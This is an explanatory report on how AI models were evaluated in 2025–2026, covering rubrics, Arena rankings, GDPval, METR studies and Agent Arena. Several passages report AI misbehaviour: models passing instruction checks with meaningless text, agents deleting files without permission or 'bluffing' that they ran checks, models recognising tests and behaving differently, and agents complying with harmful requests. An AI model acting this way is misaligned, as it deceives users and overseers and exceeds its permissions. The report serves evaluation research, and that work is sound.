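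Rubrics can also help when a stored answer exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise false steps in mathematical solutions that reach the correct final answer. It also reports that combining checks on closed problems with rubrics on open-ended questions worked better than either alone.

Other researchers have gone back to comparisons, but use an AI judge to make them. When an agent plans a trip or researches a question online, many of its attempts may be similarly good, and the judge's scores are noisy if it rates them one at a time. *ArenaRL*, which is unrelated to the voting site, compares the attempts in a tournament and trains the agent on their final ranking. The judge also sees the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use.

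### Votes combined with rubrics and tests of use

A rubric can require that a picture contain three red boats, but it can't easily describe what makes the picture attractive. In October 2026 Arena reported an experiment in which image models were trained with rewards based on both rubrics, for explicit requirements, and 5 million votes between pairs of images, for general preference. One model, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place in Arena's live image ranking. Another, Ideogram 4, overtook every open-source model listed there.

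These results show that the combination works well for Arena's own voters. They are weaker evidence that other people would prefer the images, because much of the training signal came from votes on the same site. The rankings also don't show how much of the improvement came from the rubrics.

Arena has tried a reward for software that is closer to a test. In the November 2026 experiment that raised a model's score by 50 points, the reward was based only on AI agents' attempts to use the finished application. Arena also reports that the agents' judgements made extra computation more effective when the model is used, raising its measure of success from 55.4% to 75.5%.

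An interface that suits agents may still not suit people. *Computer-Use Agents as Judges* (2025), which introduces a test of interfaces for 52 applications, points out that designers include visual appeal and other features for human users that agents don't need. A policy trained only on feedback from agents could therefore produce applications that work but that people find ugly or tiring to use.

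### Passing the check without doing the task

A program applies its check consistently, but the check usually covers only part of what the user wants. When Lambert and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions about form and reduced the KL penalty to 0.01, the model learned to satisfy the checks with text that had no useful meaning. Moving further from the starting model also generally lowered its average score across other tests.

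Something similar happened even with a penalty ten times as large. When a user asked for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs separated by dividers, the model replied only with the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". The program could not test whether the reply answered the question. A labeller would have rejected it at once, but might have missed the fifteenth e.

Programs can also pass their tests and still be wrong. Suppose a set of tests catches 95% of wrong programs. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, then out of every 100 attempts, 20 are correct and 4 wrong ones also pass, so one in six passing programs is wrong. On a problem that the model solves only 1% of the time, about five wrong programs pass for every correct one. All passing programs receive the same reward, so on the hardest problems training may mostly reinforce wrong programs.

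DeepSeek therefore put considerable effort into its tests. It had a language model write programs that generate large and awkward inputs, including some meant to make slow solutions run out of time. DeepSeek discarded invalid tests and kept those that exposed faults in solutions known to be wrong. These tests make cheating harder, but they only catch faults that resemble the ones already found.

Better tests also take longer to run. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on larger software projects because each evaluation was slow. On one of the two tests the company used for such work, R1 did only slightly better than V3.

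Agents add another difficulty because they often report on their own work. In October 2026 Arena published an index of agents' behaviour, based on 90,000 real sessions with 27 models. Newer models generally behaved better, but even leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. These false claims show why a developer shouldn't base a reward on an agent's own statement that the task is finished, though the index doesn't show that training on checkable rewards caused this behaviour.

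### What human comparisons are still used for

By 2026 developers could get many training comparisons from AI judges, but people's choices remained the main source for questions of taste. Arena has trained a reward model for images on more than 3 million human comparisons, in addition to those it uses for text, and nobody could write a rubric that covers everything those voters responded to.

Human comparisons also serve as a final test of models that developers have trained by other means. DeepSeek used Arena's votes this way for R1, although it had trained the model to be helpful using an AI's choices. Arena now suggests that developers use the automatic scores from its reward models to shortlist the most promising candidates, then run a full evaluation of those with human voters.

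## 2025 to 2026: testing on real work by expert comparison and measured outcome

AI agents now take on jobs that last hours, such as repairing a program or preparing a financial report. Software can check parts of this work, and a voter can pick the better-looking of two results, but neither method reliably shows whether the person who asked for the work could use it. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators asked professionals to compare finished work and recorded what happened when people gave agents their own tasks.

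### High scores and useful work

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to see whether they measured what they were intended to. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell a real difference from luck. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't define it clearly. Many reused existing questions because those were easy to obtain. A school exam taken without a calculator, for instance, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle harder ones.

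A more direct way to find out whether AI helps is to time people with and without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

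METR reported further results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less. Many developers had become unwilling to do some tasks without AI and left them out of the trial, which probably hid some of the benefit. The earlier slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. The developers' mistaken impressions are a more lasting problem for evaluators, because any method that asks users whether an AI helped relies on their impressions.

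METR also examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model's repair counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written repairs. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could revise a repair after a maintainer objected, so the result doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

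The tests could also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure its best models. Its staff audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original human repairs from memory, which could raise their scores.

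### Replacing tests that models have outgrown

Even a sound test stops being informative when every leading model gets nearly everything right. FrontierMath's Tier 4 contains some of the hardest mathematics problems in any benchmark, and the best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A later model can beat that score by at most 2.4 points, however much better it is at mathematics.

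Evaluators respond by replacing questions and, increasingly, by keeping the new ones secret. In October 2026, the firm Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index of model ability, which combines several benchmarks. Private questions or answers now account for 60% of the index. Its test of factual knowledge no longer includes public questions or those that models had saturated. The firm also added FrontierCode 2.0, which grades an agent's change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. METR had found that SWE-bench lacked this standard.

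In the new version, the best proprietary model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters developers release for download) widened from 3 points to 12. This could be because open-weight models had benefited more from public questions, but the new version also tests different skills. A summary score depends heavily on which tests it includes. Private questions are harder to train on, but outsiders have to trust the evaluator that the questions are fair and the answers correct.

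### What fixed tests still do better

Fixed tests are cheap, and they let a developer run the same questions on every version of a model and see which answers changed. They also reveal progress that most voters can't see. Hardly anyone on a public voting site could tell a correct answer to a Tier 4 problem from a plausible wrong one, but the test scores showed a rise from 5% to nearly 98% in fourteen months. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a benchmark also showed a drop in reading comprehension that was barely visible in labellers' preferences.

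Developers also need targeted tests to find rare dangers. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no example. OpenAI says targeted tests can look for behaviour that is extremely rare in ordinary use, while a method it calls deployment simulation shows problems that occur often enough to appear in a sample of that use.

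### Models that recognise a test

A targeted test can be easy to recognise as a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models that recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour as a result. A model might behave carefully only in situations that look like tests, which would make its score a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. According to IT之家, Arena went further when it announced its latest funding, saying that fixed benchmarks stop working once models discover that they are being tested.

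*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better in the tests.

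The gap probably arose because the models misunderstood the purpose of the test. It was largest in models that most often stated a wrong guess about that purpose. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating its true purpose or a false one changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work. This experiment is stronger evidence than the models' own remarks because the researchers controlled what the models were told. It also shows that a bad result on a safety test can mislead a developer as easily as a good one.

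Deployment simulation tries to avoid the problem by having the new model continue the openings of real conversations. Graders then look for known kinds of bad behaviour. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in these simulations as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. The researchers also compared the method's forecasts with the rates of misbehaviour after release. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, the simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 cases out of 11. It was also closer than an estimate from deliberately difficult requests in all 4 cases where they could compare the two. These are small numbers, and conversations with an earlier model can't show everything people will try with a more capable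 one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited group inside the company used a model trained for long-running tasks in 2026, the model failed in ways that none of the existing pre-release tests had captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour.

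### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

Safety tests measure whether an agent avoids doing harm. To measure how good its work is, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) returned to human comparisons in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark with a fixed set of tasks. People who do the job professionally compare the results, and their preferences determine the score.

The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. They chose 44 occupations in these sectors, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, that pay the most in total wages and involve mainly digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design drawing. A task takes an expert seven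 hours on average, and some take weeks. About five people reviewed each task before it entered the set.

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used these for its main results. Other professionals from the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, one of them by a human expert, and ranked the products. The researchers ran each model three times on each task and had three people judge each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model this way takes roughly 2,000 hours of professional time.

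Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The judges rated 47.6% of its products as good as the human expert's or better. This figure includes ties, so they preferred the model's work less often than that. OpenAI reported 70.9% on the same measure for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. If models come to win nearly every comparison, evaluators can keep measuring progress by replacing the human product with a stronger model's, which isn't possible on a test with an answer key.

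The judges could open the files and check calculations, and they had far more time than a typical voter on Arena. Two professionals still agreed on only 71% of comparisons, partly because they were also judging structure, style and appearance. Claude was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Using professional judges therefore doesn't settle how much presentation should count.

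GPT-5's formatting errors also show how easily a developer can raise a score. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work and look at its documents as images. The squares disappeared, serious errors in PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. This improved the files for anyone receiving them, although the model had not become better at law or accounting.

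Developers can also raise their scores by training on similar work, because the 220 requests are public. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes gave its own name. Judges could have guessed which model produced which work and favoured the one they preferred.

GDPval also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. Its requests contain all the necessary information, while a real client may not know what to ask for. It excludes tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing its unwritten habits, and the model can't ask questions or revise its work. In another experiment, models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. A win rate of 83% therefore doesn't mean a model can do 83% of a professional's job.

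### Replacing the professionals with an AI judge

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than the professionals agreed with one another. That is close enough for comparing models across many tasks if the grader's mistakes are random. The grader is less reliable if it regularly favours a certain style, because more comparisons won't cancel out that bias. OpenAI released the grader publicly but still recommends human experts, partly because the grader can't handle every task. Anyone can also adjust a model until this grader rates its work highly.

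Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares work produced by different models. This lets the firm rank a new model without hiring experts such as lawyers and nurses to read its output, but the ranking measures what the AI judge prefers. In October 2026 the firm removed GDPval-AA from its main index, though Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* still lists it among additional evaluations. A quarter of the index now comes from other tests of office work.

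### Agent Arena: ranking without pairwise votes

Agent Arena, which Arena opened in June 2026, gives each session a single, randomly chosen model and records how the work goes. Comparing two finished products is impractical when a user has spent an hour working with an agent, because she would have to do the job twice and correct both agents along the way.

Users give the agents their own work. In one week they submitted 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were coding, 10.8% research and 10.6% planning. Sessions averaged about 16 tool uses, such as running a command or searching the web. Users downloaded more than 50,000 files that week.

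Ordinary usage records would give a misleading ranking, since people may save their hardest problems for the model they trust most. That model could then fail more often than a weaker one given only easy work. Random assignment prevents this, because over many sessions each model gets a similar mix of users and tasks.

At launch, Arena measured five signals:

| Signal | What Arena recorded |
|---|---|
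| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last verdict on the task was "approve" or "disapprove" |
| Praise or complaint | Whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix a mistake |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after one failed through its own fault |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist |

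For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with an average one. If Ȳ_k is the average result in sessions with model k, and there are m models, the usual estimate is:

effect of model k = Ȳ_k − (Ȳ₁ + Ȳ₂ + … + Ȳ_m) / m

When calculating the averages, Arena gives recent sessions more weight. Suppose three models have these rates of confirmed success, with all sessions weighted equally:

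| Model | Sessions | Successes | Success rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 360 | 60% | +10 |
| B | 300 | 150 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 100 | 40 | 40% | −10 |

The success rate across all 1,000 sessions is 55%, but only because model A appeared most often. Averaging the three models' rates gives a baseline of 50%, which doesn't depend on how often the site showed each model. If the effects on praise were 0 for A, +7 for B and −7 for C, averaging the two signals would give A +5, B +3.5 and C −8.5. The number of sessions still affects certainty, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way for C's success rate and about 4 for A's.

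Users can still misjudge the work under random assignment. Someone who can't read code may approve a program that will fail next week, just as the developers in METR's study wrongly thought that AI had saved them time. A model's developers could also raise its ratings by making it friendlier. Friendliness has less effect on errors reported by the computer, which is a good reason to include them, but a session without such errors can still produce a useless report.

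The ranking covers only the main model in each agent. An agent also needs a harness, the software that supplies tools and decides what information the model receives. Arena tested 21 combinations of models and coding harnesses in September 2026 and found that the harness could greatly change the cost even when success rates were similar. A company might therefore get different results from the same model in its own software. Arena plans to add rankings of harnesses, whose effects its method can also estimate if they are assigned at random.

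### Why Arena redefined its signals

Two of the original signals were flawed because they counted only turns on which a model had gone wrong. Steerability, for example, counted only turns on which a user had corrected the agent. Suppose model A needs correcting on 10 turns out of 100 and fixes 6 of those mistakes, while model B needs correcting on 40 and fixes 32. Steerability would be 60% for A and 80% for B, although A made a quarter as many mistakes and left half as many unfixed. Random assignment makes the models' sessions comparable as a whole, but it doesn't make the turns Arena selects from them comparable, because each model goes wrong on different turns.

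On 30 September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections count more heavily against a model than a mistake it fixes at once. On 12 October Arena replaced bash recovery with bash reliability, which measures failures per command. The old signal excluded sessions without errors and counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even an unrelated one. Arena also began using an AI judge to identify failures, because its simple rules had flagged empty search results as errors and missed some real errors.

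Many models changed position as a result. A developer could also exploit the new measure of reliability by having an agent run extra harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder. An agent with 2 failures in 10 commands has a failure rate of 20%, but 30 more successful commands would lower the rate to 5% without improving the work.

Arena updated its signals and definitions again on 18 November and introduced an Agent Arena Index. Rankings from before and after such changes are not directly comparable unless Arena recalculates the old ones, as it promised to do for steerability and bash reliability. Fixed benchmarks avoid this problem, because a score of 80% on the same questions means the same thing a year later.

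### The Alignment Index: what users don't notice

Agent Arena's records also contain failures that a satisfied user would not report. When a request has several parts, agents usually complete all of them, and when they don't, they mostly leave one unfinished. More rarely, an agent presents incomplete work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". If the user believes the agent, they will press "approve", and the task will count as a success in the confirmed-success signal.

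The Alignment Index, Arena's October 2026 ranking of 27 models, counts such false claims along with unauthorised actions and misattributed statements. An agent's final message may look the same whether or not the agent ran the checks it reports, so a person voting on that message can't tell whether the report is true. A record of the agent's commands can show whether it ran the checks.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Claude Fable 5 had led Arena's text ranking a month earlier, so a model whose replies win votes isn't necessarily among the most trustworthy when it acts.

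An agent that does very little will commit few of these failures. It could ask permission before every step and claim almost nothing in its final report. Similarly, a chatbot that makes no factual claims can't lose one of Arena's factuality votes. A buyer therefore needs to read the index alongside the measures of success.

### Dangerous requests and a return to a fixed test

User satisfaction is an even worse guide when the user wants something harmful, because a person trying to set up a scam will approve of the agent that helps and complain about the one that refuses. Arena therefore did not use votes or live sessions for its first ranking of agent safety, published on 3 December 2026. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, it picked 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in a sandbox,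 a closed environment without internet access or real accounts. Other models then judged whether the tested model had helped with the request.

On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, the best, to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the worst. Given five tries at each request, the models complied at least once with an average of 28.8% of requests, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash with 68.3%. If every request had the same 15% chance of success on each try, five tries would succeed about 56% of the time. The actual average is lower because the models consistently refused some requests and were vulnerable to others, so repetition helps an attacker less than the 15% rate alone would suggest.

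Judges who saw only the agents' final replies would have missed part of the danger. In 29.5% of cases, a model used a tool before refusing. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply. This doesn't prove that making a model write first would make it safer, because models may start by writing when they are already going to refuse.

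This is a benchmark because its requests and scoring were fixed in advance, though the requests come from real users. It also has the usual weaknesses of a benchmark, since no person was there to argue with a refusal and a model might have detected that the setting was artificial. Arena describes the ranking as a preview and plans to test proprietary models in the same way.
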